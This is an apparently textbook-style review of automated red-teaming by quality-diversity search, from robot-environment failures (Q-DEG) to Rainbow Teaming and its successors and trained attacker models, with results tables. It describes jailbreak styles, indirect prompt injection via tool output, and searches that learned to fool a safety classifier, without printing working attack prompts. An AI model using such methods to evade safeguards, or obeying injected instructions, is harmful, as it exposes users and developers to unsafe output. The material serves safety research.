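A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the bowl next to the plate". In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested $\pi_0$-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$. On ten standard tasks in a simulator, all three models succeeded in more than 96% of attempts. The search changed the surroundings but kept the instruction the same.

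Each environment was a list of 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, camera and light, the angle of the camera, and the colors of the background and reflections. Random changes could make an instruction no longer match the scene, such as by moving the bowl away from the plate. A repair program then moved the objects as little as possible to make the scene match again, and the search received less reward for proposing an environment that needed repair.

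The model tried each environment four times. Fitness was the share of failed attempts, except that an environment where all four failed scored zero. One success proves the task is possible, without any better policy for comparison, and provides an example for later training. But the rule also excludes the most serious failures. If a model succeeds one time in ten, all four attempts fail about 66% of the time, and the environment then scores zero. The rule also rewards some chance failures. A model with a success rate of 96.8%, as $\pi_0$-FAST had on the standard tasks, fails at least one of four attempts about 12% of the time.

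For the descriptor, Zhao and colleagues recorded the activity of the model's last layer before the output at the start of each attempt. They compressed these 1,024 to 4,096 numbers into two, which preserved about half of the variation, and divided the resulting plane into a grid of 100 by 100 cells. The descriptor therefore separates scenes that the model represents differently at the start, but it doesn't record what goes wrong afterwards.

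With four attempts, fitness can take only a few values, so new environments often tie with the current elite. Q-DEG therefore gives each cell a threshold that starts at zero and rises slowly. An environment with a failure rate of 0.5 in an empty cell earns 0.5, and the threshold then moves a tenth of the way to 0.5, reaching 0.05. The next such environment in that cell still earns 0.45. Ties therefore still help guide the search, but a cell becomes less rewarding as failures accumulate there.

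Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with random changes near the standard settings and with CMA-ES, which optimized only for failure rate. Each method had 3,200 attempts, enough to test 800 environments, and each found hundreds in which a model sometimes failed. Q-DEG's environments were the most varied for all three models, as measured by a separate network that compared pictures of the scenes. This is better evidence of variety than coverage of Q-DEG's own grid, but it measures differences in how the scenes looked, not in how the robots failed. CMA-ES found about as many failures as Q-DEG on the two weaker models, but they clustered around a few arrangements. On $\pi_{0.5}$, the most robust model, Q-DEG also found more failures.

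Sampling evenly from the full range of settings produced no usable environments for $\pi_0$-FAST and only 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for $\pi_{0.5}$, because the models usually failed every attempt. Nobody knows how many of those tasks a better robot could have done.

To repair the model, the researchers trained it to imitate the shortest successful attempt from each environment where it had sometimes failed. They set aside a fifth of each method's environments for testing. The table gives success rates before and after training on the environments Q-DEG found.

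| Test environments | $\pi_0$-FAST (%) | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | $\pi_{0.5}$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 96.8 → 89.6 | 96.2 → 93.8 | 98.4 → 95.6 |
| Found by random changes | 29.2 → 48.7 | 56.3 → 78.1 | 77.4 → 88.1 |
| Found by CMA-ES | 27.9 → 29.8 | 45.8 → 75.8 | 55.0 → 58.0 |
| Found by Q-DEG | 54.8 → 56.1 | 47.2 → 69.1 | 38.0 → 81.8 |

Training clearly helped OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$, but slightly reduced their performance on the standard tasks. $\pi_0$-FAST mostly improved only slightly, and its performance on the standard tasks fell more. The 77.4% in the table also confirms that some of the failures were accidents. Every environment in that group was included because $\pi_{0.5}$ had succeeded in at most three of four attempts, or 75%, yet the untrained model exceeded that rate on average when it tried them again.

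Training on Q-DEG's environments gave every model its best average result over the four rows. It beat the next best training set by nine points for OpenVLA-OFT, but beat CMA-ES by less than two for $\pi_{0.5}$. Variety may not explain all of the difference, because a search that finds more environments also supplies more training examples.

The last experiment used a physical robot arm and two tasks, grasping a bowl in the middle of a table and grasping one next to a plate. Zhao and colleagues built simulated copies of both tasks, trained a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ on them, and ran each search in simulation with 832 attempts. They then tested the original and repaired models on the real arm, with 20 trials per task. The original model had extra training on its old examples so that all models had trained equally long.

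On the second task, the original model often moved toward the same empty spot to one side of the bowl, which suggests that it had partly memorized locations. Models trained on the other searches' environments also tended to cluster around the wrong spots. The model trained with Q-DEG went to the right bowl more consistently, so training on simulated failures seems to have helped on a real robot. But the researchers did not recreate Q-DEG's simulated scenes on the real table, so they did not test whether the model would also fail in them there.

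## How does Rainbow Teaming search for varied attacks on language models?

Rainbow Teaming is a version of MAP-Elites in which language models mutate and judge the candidates. Each candidate is a prompt, each cell stands for one kind of attack, and a cell's elite is the prompt that has drawn the most harmful reply from the target so far. Samvelyan and colleagues, who published the method in 2024, modeled it on MADRID, the search for weaknesses in a football-playing program. Searches for failures can produce tests that no system could pass, such as a bend too sharp for any car. This matters less here because a language model can decline any harmful request, so every harmful reply is a failure it could have avoided.

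Rainbow Teaming uses a quality-diversity method partly because one attack can be a stepping stone to another. An attack that works for one kind of harm, such as planning a crime, may need only small changes to work for another, such as hacking.

### One iteration, step by step

The grid for the safety tests has ten risk categories, such as self-harm, fraud and cybercrime, and ten attack styles, such as role play, slang, misspellings and emotional manipulation. That makes 100 cells. The search starts with prompts that a language model writes for the risk categories and then rewrites in the different styles. Each iteration has six steps:

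1. Pick a parent prompt from the archive at random, with equal chances for all.
2. Pick a destination cell, favoring cells where the current elite is weak.
3. Have the mutator rewrite the parent to fit the destination's risk category, then rewrite the result to fit its attack style.
4. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's.
5. Send the new prompt to the target and record the reply.
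6. Have the judge compare this reply with the one that the destination's elite drew, and keep the prompt with the more harmful reply. If the cell is empty, store the new prompt without a comparison.

Suppose the parent is a role-play prompt about planning a crime, and the destination is the cell for fraud and misspellings. The mutator first changes the subject to fraud and then adds misspellings. Samvelyan and colleagues used Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as both mutator and judge.

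Unlike ordinary MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming picks a cell before rewriting a prompt and assumes that the new prompt belongs there. Samvelyan and colleagues give three reasons. The search doesn't need a classifier to sort the prompts, and such classifiers make mistakes. Without a target cell, the mutator might miss whole categories. The search can also avoid cells that already hold a strong attack. The drawback is that a prompt may be stored in a cell that doesn't match its content.

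The paper contradicts itself on how the search picks the destination. According to the text, the choice favors cells with low fitness, where fitness is the probability that a reply is unsafe according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. But the printed formula gives a cell $z$ with fitness $F[z]$ a probability

$$p(z) \propto e^{F[z]/t},$$

which favors high fitness. With the paper's setting of $t = 0.1$, it would pick a cell with fitness 0.9 about 1,100 times as often as one with fitness 0.2. The text is almost certainly right, and the formula lacks a minus sign. Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024), in *Ruby Teaming*, an extension of the method, print the exponent as $(1 - F[z])/t$, which makes the weak cell 1,100 times as likely instead.

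The filter in the fourth step uses BLEU, a score for how many word sequences two texts share, and discards about 24% of the rewrites. Without the filter, the search tends to copy a few successful prompts into many cells.

Each iteration processes a batch of 16 or 32 prompts (the paper gives both figures) and calls the mutator twice, the target once and the judge four times. A run of 2,000 iterations produces 32,000 or 64,000 rewritten prompts for 100 cells. A typical run took about two days on a large computing cluster.

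### Why the judge compares replies instead of scoring them

The first version of Rainbow Teaming used the classifier's probability of "unsafe" as fitness, and a new prompt replaced the elite if the target model's reply to it scored higher. According to a later account in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the search then found prompts that fooled the classifier instead of prompts that made the target model give unsafe replies. The researchers switched to a judge that compared replies in pairs, which was harder to fool.

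Samvelyan and colleagues later tested both versions on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The scoring version had the higher success rate according to Llama Guard, the classifier it was optimizing against, but the lower one according to GPT-4, which was not used in the search. The scoring version's archive also almost stopped changing once its elites' replies reached a probability of 1.0, because no later prompt could beat that score. A judge that compares two replies can still rank one above the other when both are plainly unsafe.

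In the final method, the judge sees only the replies and votes several times, with the order swapped between votes, because language models comparing two texts tend to favor one position. The archive kept changing until the end of the run, which Samvelyan and colleagues take as a sign that the prompts were still improving. This is weak evidence, since a judge that sometimes picked the milder reply would also keep the archive changing. The better result with GPT-4 supports the comparisons more directly.

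The final version still uses Llama Guard's score, but only to choose the destination cell. A prompt that Llama Guard scores too highly can make a weak cell look strong, so the search visits that cell less often, but the score can't get the prompt into the archive.

### How often did the attacks succeed?

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search three times against each of four small open models. After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 rated the replies to about 92% of the archived prompts as unsafe for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The rate was also at least 90% for the versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters.

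These rates describe the final archive, where each cell's elite has been selected over hundreds of attempts. A rate of 92% means that the search found a working attack for about 92 of the 100 cells, not that 92% of individual rewrites worked. The rate serves much the same purpose as coverage in robotics. Coverage in the usual sense would be uninformative here, because any prompt can fill an empty cell even if the target refuses it.

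The results also depend on the target's system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's text. The main tests used no system prompt. Adding Meta's original system prompt for Llama 2, which stressed safety, lowered the attack success rate from 92% to 51% when measured with GPT-4 and from 95% to 74% when measured with Llama Guard. Meta had withdrawn that prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless questions. A system prompt containing only an instruction to be helpful lowered the rates to 82% and 93%, respectively.

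Two further experiments tested whether the archive helps the search. One version of the method wrote every new prompt from scratch, first for a risk category and then for a style. Another improved each cell's prompt separately and always returned the rewrite to the same cell. Both had lower success rates against Llama 2-chat 7B than the full method. So using earlier prompts helped, and so did moving them between cells, as Mouret and Clune's ancestry records had suggested for neural networks.

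### Aiming at specific requests

In another test, Samvelyan and colleagues used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, to compare Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, a method in which an attacker model repeatedly revises its prompt for one given request. Rainbow Teaming produced 1,000 prompts, spread evenly over the requests, and PAIR produced 2,000 with the same attacker model. They tried each prompt four times and counted it as successful if at least one reply was harmful.

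Llama Guard classified 66 of Rainbow Teaming's prompts as successful, covering 41 of the requests, compared with 14 of PAIR's, covering 11. Rainbow Teaming's prompts were also more varied in wording, with a Self-BLEU of 0.51 against PAIR's 0.74. But the benchmark's own classifier counted far fewer successes for both methods, with eight for Rainbow Teaming, covering seven requests, and one for PAIR. An earlier published run of PAIR with a different attacker model had succeeded on four requests by the same classifier, which narrows Rainbow Teaming's lead to seven requests against four.

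Even the looser count amounts to only 6.6% of Rainbow Teaming's prompts, compared with more than 90% in the archives. The benchmark is harder because each request fixes what the reply has to contain. In the 100-cell archive, a prompt about fraud can succeed with any harmful reply about fraud, so the search can drift toward whatever the target will answer. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less likely to produce an attack for one particular purpose, and they count this as some protection against misuse. A full archive therefore shows defenders that each category has a weak spot, but gives little indication of how hard it would be to get a given answer.

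### A trivia archive

The same algorithm can look for ordinary mistakes. Samvelyan and colleagues searched for trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B gets wrong, using a three-dimensional grid of ten topics, four question words (who, what, when and where) and ten length ranges.

A wrong answer reveals little about a model if the question has no correct answer, so Rainbow Teaming compared the small model's answers with those of a stronger model, Llama 2-chat 70B, much as MADRID had used other football policies for comparison. A question had a fitness of 1 if the judge found it factual and preferred the larger model's answer. Otherwise it had a fitness of 0.1, and the archive kept it only if its cell was empty, as a possible stepping stone. One successful question was about the name of the ship in *Moby-Dick*, which the small model gave as the USS Enterprise.

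After 1,000 iterations, the search had filled 97% of the cells, with an average fitness of 0.91. Since fitness was either 1 or 0.1, the judge had decided that about nine in ten of the stored questions defeated the small model. A version that wrote every question from scratch filled 90% of the cells, with an average fitness of 0.79. Its wording was less varied, and it left gaps especially among the short questions. Stepping stones therefore helped, but a generator without them already did fairly well.

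The larger model is an imperfect reference. One question that counted as a success asked where a "famous equation" about gravity was first proposed. The small model answered "Galileo" and the large one "Cambridge". The small model was wrong to name a person instead of a place, but the question is too vague to have a clear answer.

In a third application, the grid sorted requests for help with cyberattacks by tactic and length. An automatic classifier rated all 100 prompts in each archive as successful, but human experts agreed on only 80% to 94% of them.

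### Do the attacks work on other models?

An attack that exploits a general weakness should also work on models it was not designed for. Samvelyan and colleagues tried the final archives for each target on the other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in four tries, according to Llama Guard.

| Archive built against | Llama 2-chat 7B (%) | Llama 3-Instruct 8B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) | Vicuna 7B (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
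|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95 | 57 | 64 | 67 | 48 |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36 | 90 | 82 | 75 | 66 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 10 | 96 | 65 | 12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3 | 16 | 93 | 93 | 41 |

On average, the success rate on another model was half the rate on the original target, but results varied widely. Archives built against the two Llama models, which were harder to attack, worked on most of the others, while the archive built against Mistral 7B almost never worked on Llama 2. The algorithm should produce this pattern, because if a simple prompt gets a harmful reply from Mistral, a more elaborate one has no advantage in the comparison unless its reply is more harmful. The search therefore does little to develop attacks that would get past a better-defended model.

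The table also shows that attacks found against one model can understate another model's weaknesses. A developer who tested Llama 2 with only the Mistral archive would have measured a 1% success rate, while a search aimed at Llama 2 itself reached 95%. An archive built against last year's models could mislead a tester in the same way. Transfer is more useful in practice when a tester searches against a small open model and then tries the results on a commercial one. Attacks from the Llama 3 archive worked on GPT-4o two times out of three.

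### Why did the repaired model fail a new search?

To test whether the archives can help fix the weaknesses they expose, Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B, containing 1,500 prompts in total. They used 12 for training and held out the other three. A larger Llama 2 model, given a system prompt written for the purpose, generated a safe refusal for each training prompt, and the researchers then trained the 7B model to imitate these refusals.

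According to GPT-4, 92% of the 300 held-out prompts succeeded before training and 0.3% afterwards. Llama Guard's figures were 95% and 0.7%. PAIR's success rate on the JailbreakBench requests fell from 14% to zero. Scores on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge each fell by less than one percentage point, and a separate model's helpfulness ratings of the replies hardly changed. These evaluations did not measure how often the retrained model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, which was the problem with the old system prompt.

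Samvelyan and colleagues then reran Rainbow Teaming from the beginning, this time against the repaired model. After 2,000 iterations, 39% of the archived prompts succeeded.

The two results measure different things. The wording of the held-out prompts was new to the model, but they came from the same mutator, the same grid and a search against the same original model. For each of the 100 cells, the model had already trained on 12 prompts with the same risk category and style. The 0.3% therefore shows how well the training carried over to more attacks produced the same way, all of which had been selected for their success against the model before that training.

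The new search could adapt. If a prompt drew a slightly worse reply from the repaired model, it won its comparison and became a parent for further attempts. The search also had many more tries. Suppose each attempt at a cell had an independent 0.3% chance of success. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - 0.997^{300} \approx 0.59.$$

This shows how a model can resist nearly every attack in a fixed test and still fail in a large share of the cells when an attacker keeps trying. It isn't a prediction, because real attempts are related to one another and a newly rewritten prompt is usually weaker than the elite prompt a cell ends up with.

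For a developer worried about determined attackers, 39% is the more relevant figure, and it is still a large improvement on 92%. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of search and training to lower it more, though they did not run any. Later rounds may find less varied attacks, because in Tava's experiments, attackers trained against a target that was being repaired lost much of their variety after a while. An archive with fixed cells should be less prone to this, but one round of repair is too few to tell.

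All the repair experiments used a Llama 2 model. The researchers used Llama 3 only as a target for attacks, even though many of them worked at Meta, which makes it. They describe using Rainbow Teaming to train new models as an opportunity for future work, and do not say whether Meta used it for Llama 3.

### What did the successors change?

Later versions kept the grid of risk categories and attack styles but changed other parts of the search. Their reported gains over Rainbow Teaming are large, but the baseline in these papers is much weaker than the original. It used much smaller mutators, and its success rates against Llama models ranged from 36% to 60% as measured by Llama Guard classifiers, compared with 90% or more in the original paper.

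*Ruby Teaming* adds a memory to the archive, which keeps the last three winning prompts for each cell and a short critique of each. A critic model writes the critique after reading the target's reply. The mutator is given these prompts and critiques when it rewrites a prompt for that cell, so it can draw on what worked before and why. Toh and colleagues used a grid of 110 cells, and a model with 7 billion parameters served as mutator, judge and critic.

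The memory raised the success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B from 54% to 74%. More than half of this gain came from two of the 11 risk categories, privacy (from 30% to 90%) and specialized advice such as medical or legal guidance (from 0% to 70%). Toh and colleagues also report greater diversity, which they measure by how evenly the successful prompts are spread over the risk categories. That measure rises whenever an empty category gains successful prompts, and it doesn't compare the prompts with each other. After 1,000 iterations, the success rate was 62% with two remembered prompts per cell, 65% with three and 49% with four. The drop from three to four is hard to explain and may partly be chance.

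They could not reproduce Rainbow Teaming's original success rates, which they attributed mainly to their mutator having a tenth of the parameters. A later study from the same group, *FERRET* (Pala, Toh and colleagues, 2025), narrows down what goes wrong. Its mutator writes several candidates at each step. A filter keeps only those that the classifier Llama Guard 2 assigns to the destination cell's risk category, and a scoring function picks the best of them. The table compares plain Rainbow Teaming, Rainbow Teaming with only the filter added, and Ferret with four scoring functions. Llama Guard 2 counts a reply as a success only if it violates the cell's risk category, while GPT-4 counts any unsafe reply.

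| Method | Llama 2-chat 7B, Llama Guard 2 (%) | Llama 2-chat 7B, GPT-4 (%) | Llama 3-Instruct 8B, Llama Guard 2 (%) | Llama 3-Instruct 8B, GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 49 | 92 | 60 | 90 |
| Rainbow Teaming with filter | 89 | 81 | 92 | 80 |
| Ferret, Llama Guard 2 score | 100 | 78 | 100 | 76 |
| Ferret, comparisons by a judge | 97 | 75 | 99 | 89 |
| Ferret, judge and Llama Guard 2 score | 94 | 91 | 95 | 80 |
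| Ferret, trained reward model | 95 | 95 | 94 | 89 |

Pala and colleagues highlight the rise from 49% to 95% with the reward model, a network they trained on 24,000 comparisons to rank prompts by harmfulness. But the filter alone accounts for 40 of those 46 percentage points. When GPT-4 judged the results, plain Rainbow Teaming already succeeded 92% of the time. Ferret's best version added three points on Llama 2 and none on Llama 3.

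The small mutator got unsafe replies from Llama 2 about as often as the original mutator had, but many of the replies were outside the intended risk category. In the privacy row, GPT-4 rated 90% of the replies as unsafe, while Llama Guard 2 found a privacy violation in only 20%. The search chooses a cell first and never checks that the result belongs there, so a grid can look full of successes in 11 risk categories when the replies belong to fewer. Pala and colleagues' filter addresses this, although the improvement is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because Llama Guard 2 both filters the prompts and measures the success rate.

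The row for the Llama Guard 2 score matches Samvelyan and colleagues' earlier finding. A search that maximized one classifier's score reached a success rate of 100% according to that classifier, but less than 80% according to another. With the reward model, the two classifiers gave nearly equal rates. The search with the reward model also took 45% less time than Rainbow Teaming with the filter to reach a success rate of 75% as measured by Llama Guard 2, but only 15% less to reach 90%.

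### Several prompts per cell

In *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025), each archive cell holds every prompt whose fitness is above 0.6, instead of a single elite. Dang, Ngo and Hy argue that keeping only one discards attacks that might have exposed other weaknesses or served as parents. The archives of fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues built also kept only one elite per cell.

Comparing every new prompt with everything in its cell would take too many calls to a judge, so Dang and colleagues went back to scoring each prompt. Its fitness is the probability of "unsafe" given by a small version of Llama Guard 3. In each iteration, the mutator writes 20 candidates for the destination cell, a filter removes those with similar wording, and every remaining candidate that scores above the threshold goes into the archive.

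The RainbowPlus paper tested four models with seven to nine billion parameters, starting from prompts in six datasets. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 36% to 47% with Rainbow Teaming and 70% to 76% with RainbowPlus. On Gemma 2 9B, Rainbow Teaming mostly stayed below 6%, while RainbowPlus exceeded 80% on five of the datasets and reached 40% on the other. The paper's headline figure of 95.55%, on Ministral 8B, comes from a variant that reports only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. For the full archive, the rate was 87%, compared with 54% for Rainbow Teaming.

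The measured success rates may be too high because the evaluator was a larger model from the same Llama Guard 3 family as the scorer, and related classifiers are likely to share some mistakes. Samvelyan et al. and Pala et al. both saw success rates drop when GPT-4 checked attacks that a search had selected using Llama Guard scores.

Dang and colleagues also report about 100 times as many unique prompts, 10,418 against 100 on Ministral. Rainbow Teaming's number is the size of its grid, so the comparison shows that the new archive has no such limit, not that the search found 100 times as many weaknesses. The diversity score was about 0.84 for both methods, but it covered only one prompt per cell because measuring all of them would have taken too long, so the variety of the large archive is unknown. The filter, as they describe it, compares candidates from the same batch with one another, so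 near-copies from different iterations could build up in a cell.

Storing more prompts per cell only partly helps with conflation. In the earlier example of a chatbot with six faults in two cells, such an archive could have kept a prompt for each fault. But once the search had found one fault in a cell, nothing would have steered it toward the others in that cell, since another prompt that exposed the same fault would have qualified just as well.

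### How do these searches fare against newer models?

Most of the high success rates come from open models released in 2023 and 2024. Dang and colleagues also tested RainbowPlus on two commercial OpenAI models, using the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark and ten rewrites per request. They counted a request as a success if any of its rewrites worked. RainbowPlus succeeded on 29% of the requests with GPT-4o Mini but only 6% with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model from 2025. Sending the requests unchanged to GPT-4.1 Nano worked for 3.3% of them.

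AutoDAN-Turbo, a rival method that first practices and refines its attack strategies, succeeded on 20.5% of the requests against GPT-4.1 Nano, so RainbowPlus missed attacks that another search found. Dang and colleagues suspect that RainbowPlus missed them because it has no practice phase. They also limited RainbowPlus to 400 iterations, one for each request, which left it little chance to build on earlier prompts. On ten older open models, RainbowPlus succeeded on 79% to 98% of the requests. Its average over all 12 models, which mostly reflects the older ones, was higher than AutoDAN-Turbo's, 81.1% against 77.2%.

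*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to three commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its grid sorts attacks by strategy and by how they encode the request. The cells where attacks succeeded differed between models. GPT-4o-mini, for example, was vulnerable to hypothetical framing and to requests spread over several conversation turns. The archive therefore shows which kinds of attack each model is vulnerable to, which a single success rate cannot show.

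*RedTWIZ* (2025) extends the grid to conversations by adapting Ferret's archive so that each cell holds a sequence of messages. It bases fitness mainly on whether the target ends up writing malicious code. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by the similarity of their text instead of using a fixed grid.

Rainbow Teaming, Ruby Teaming, Ferret and RainbowPlus never update the mutator's parameters. Only the archive records what a run reveals about the target, so a search against a new target has to start from stored prompts or from scratch. Wang and colleagues instead use the quality-diversity approach to train the model that writes the attacks.

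## Can an attacker model be trained to stay varied?

A Rainbow Teaming archive holds a fixed number of prompts, while a trained attacker can write new ones on demand. Wang and colleagues also expect a trained attacker's prompts to transfer better to other targets. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stable-GFlowNet* that archive searches have difficulty finding strong attacks because the searches depend on how well a fixed mutator follows instructions.

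An archive is better at keeping old attacks, though. A MAP-Elites cell keeps its elite regardless of changes in other cells. A trained attacker has a single set of parameters, so an update that makes one attack more likely must make others less likely. In Tava's follow-up study, the attacker had almost stopped writing attacks that still worked 52% of the time. An archive would have kept at least one of them if the descriptor had put them in a different cell from the attacker's most common attack.

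### Paying the attacker for new prompts

Standard training maximizes the average harm score minus a penalty for drifting from the untrained attacker, but the penalty only slows the collapse onto a few successful prompts. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) point out that the collapse also happens because neither the score nor the penalty rewards the attacker for writing prompts it hasn't written before, so it can keep choosing at random among a few known ones.

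Their method adds two kinds of reward, which are the two middle terms of the new objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The term with $\log \pi(x)$ is an entropy bonus, which gives a larger reward for prompts the attacker rarely writes. Before weighting, the bonus is 0.7 for a prompt the attacker writes half the time and 6.9 for one it writes once in a thousand times. Hong and colleagues found that randomness alone added little coverage, since an attacker can choose very randomly among a few different prompts.

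The terms $B_i$ are novelty bonuses, which compare a prompt with the set $\mathcal{X}$ of all prompts written so far in training. One is the negative of Self-BLEU and responds to wording. The other responds to meaning and adds up similarities between embeddings:

$$B_{\cos}(x) = -\sum_{x' \in \mathcal{X}} \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of $x$. A prompt's bonus shrinks as the attacker repeats it, much as the novelty score of a maze position falls once robots have been there.

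Unlike Lehman and Stanley's score, which uses only the nearest neighbors, this sum covers the whole history. Suppose the attacker has written 99 prompts about fraud and one about hacking, and similarity is 0.9 between prompts on the same topic and 0.1 between prompts on different topics. Another hacking prompt gets a bonus of −10.8 and a prompt on a new topic gets −10.0, so the near-repeat scores almost as well as the new topic. Gomes and colleagues saw the same weakness in mazes when they compared each robot with the whole population. *DiveR-CT* (2024), which presents a later method for training attackers, reports that such history-based rewards encourage variety early on but become less effective as training continues, and this weakness may help explain why.

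Hong and colleagues first tested the method with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as both attacker and target. The attacker added a few words to the beginning of a film review, and the target continued the text. Over three runs, the bonuses produced about as many toxic continuations as ordinary reinforcement learning, with more variety in wording and meaning. Against models trained to follow instructions, the method found more effective attacks than the alternatives. Another research group had proposed rewarding variety in the target's replies, but this did not make the prompts varied, perhaps because the attacker can get different replies by reusing old prompts.

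These tests measured variety by word overlap and embedding distance, which the bonuses also reward. Hong and colleagues also measured variety across everything an attacker wrote during training. That is fair if the tester saves every prompt. But an attacker could produce one narrow kind of prompt after another, so that its full history is varied even though its output at any given time, including the end of training, is narrow.

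### A different goal for every attack

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem into two steps. First, a language model produces a large set of goals, each with a criterion for judging whether an attack has achieved it. The model can invent these goals from a few examples or extract them from collections of attacks written by people. It can do this without further training because the goals needn't come with working attacks.

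The attacker then trains on goals drawn from this set. For harmful requests, its main reward is

$$R = 0.5\, R_{\text{goal}} + 0.5\, R_{\text{general}},$$

where $R_{\text{goal}}$ is a language model's probability that the reply meets the goal's criterion, and $R_{\text{general}}$ is the score from OpenAI's general moderation classifier. A further reward keeps the attack close to an example of the goal. Since the attacker doesn't choose its goals, it can't raise its average by abandoning the hard ones. It can still collect half the reward for missing them, though. A harmful reply on the wrong subject might score 0.05 for the goal and 0.9 in general, for an average of about 0.48.

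The method also works for indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the target reads, such as a tool's output. A criterion written for each goal can detect whether the attack succeeded even when the hidden instruction is harmless in itself, such as an instruction to answer in another language, and a general harm classifier would therefore miss it.

Beutel and colleagues found that this attacker did well on the usual measures of variety but often relied on a small set of tactics. In Tava's follow-up, the attacker had 96 assigned aims, but one opening still came to dominate. The average distance between attacks with *different* aims fell by about 40% in the main run. A varied list of goals therefore produces attacks on varied subjects, but not necessarily varied methods.

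Beutel and colleagues vary the tactics by letting the attacker make several attempts at the same goal in sequence. The attacker sees its earlier attempts each time, and the reward favors attacks that succeed and differ from them. The measure of difference focuses mainly on style or tactic. For instance, if the attacker has already tried a fictional setting, another story with new characters should earn less than a change of approach. Beutel and colleagues report attacks that were highly effective and considerably more varied than those from earlier general methods, on both harmful requests and prompt injection.

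### Writing attacks in proportion to their reward

A GFlowNet (short for generative flow network) doesn't try to maximize the average reward. It trains a model to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$\pi(x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x R(x),$$

where $R(x)$ is the average harm score of prompt $x$, and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lee and colleagues were the first to train attackers this way, in 2024. If one prompt works 90% of the time and another 80%, the ideal GFlowNet attacker writes the better one 1.125 times as often. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning with a weak penalty, it became about 22,000 times as common.

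Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so training has to estimate $Z$ along the way. The usual loss for a prompt is

$$\big(\log Z_\theta + \log \pi(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2,$$

where $Z_\theta$ is the current estimate. The loss is zero when $\pi(x) = R(x)/Z_\theta$. Suppose there are only three prompts, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The correct $Z$ is 2, and the attacker should write them 45%, 40% and 15% of the time. If the estimate is 1, the loss asks for 90%, 80% and 30%, which is impossible. While the attacker falls short of these shares, each update pushes up whichever prompt it has just written, and the prompts it already favors come up most often. Kwon and colleagues blame poor estimates of $Z$ for unstable training and for the mode collapse that GFlowNets were supposed to prevent.

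Their version, Stable-GFlowNet, compares prompts in pairs:

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right]^2.$$

$Z$ cancels out, so if two prompts earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, the attacker should write the first three times as often as the second, whatever the other prompts earn. Kwon and colleagues prove that the ideal attacker is the same as before. They also skip pairs with nearly equal rewards, because the difference may be noise from the target or the judge. Two equally good attacks are still balanced through other prompts, since an attacker that writes each of them three times as often as the same weaker prompt must write both equally often.

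Gibberish is a separate problem because a harm classifier may give a meaningless string a score of 0.2 or 0.3. Meaningless strings far outnumber sensible prompts, so an attacker that matched the scores exactly would write mostly nonsense. Without a safeguard, attackers trained with either the old or the new loss found no working attacks. The usual safeguard multiplies the reward by the prompt's probability under a reference model, which keeps the attacker close to what that model would have written. Stable-GFlowNet instead checks only the least likely words in a prompt and sets the reward to zero if they are too improbable.

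Kwon and colleagues trained an attacker with 1.5 billion parameters against a target of the same size and drew 1,024 prompts from it. They grouped successful prompts with similar embeddings and counted each group as one attack. The table gives averages over three trials. Jailbreak-R1 is a larger attacker that another team trained against other targets.

| Attacker | Success rate (%) | Different attacks |
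|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.7 | 3 |
| With novelty bonus | 36.8 | 4 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1 | 33 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4 | 75 |
| Ordinary GFlowNet | 93.8 | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6 | 134 |

The novelty bonus did much worse here than in the paper by Hong and colleagues. This may be partly because Kwon and colleagues sampled from the attacker at the end of training instead of counting everything it had written. They also ran this baseline themselves and may not have chosen the best weights for the bonuses, which are hard to tune. Jailbreak-R1 had about 75 successes, so nearly every one counted as different, and only its success rate limited its total.

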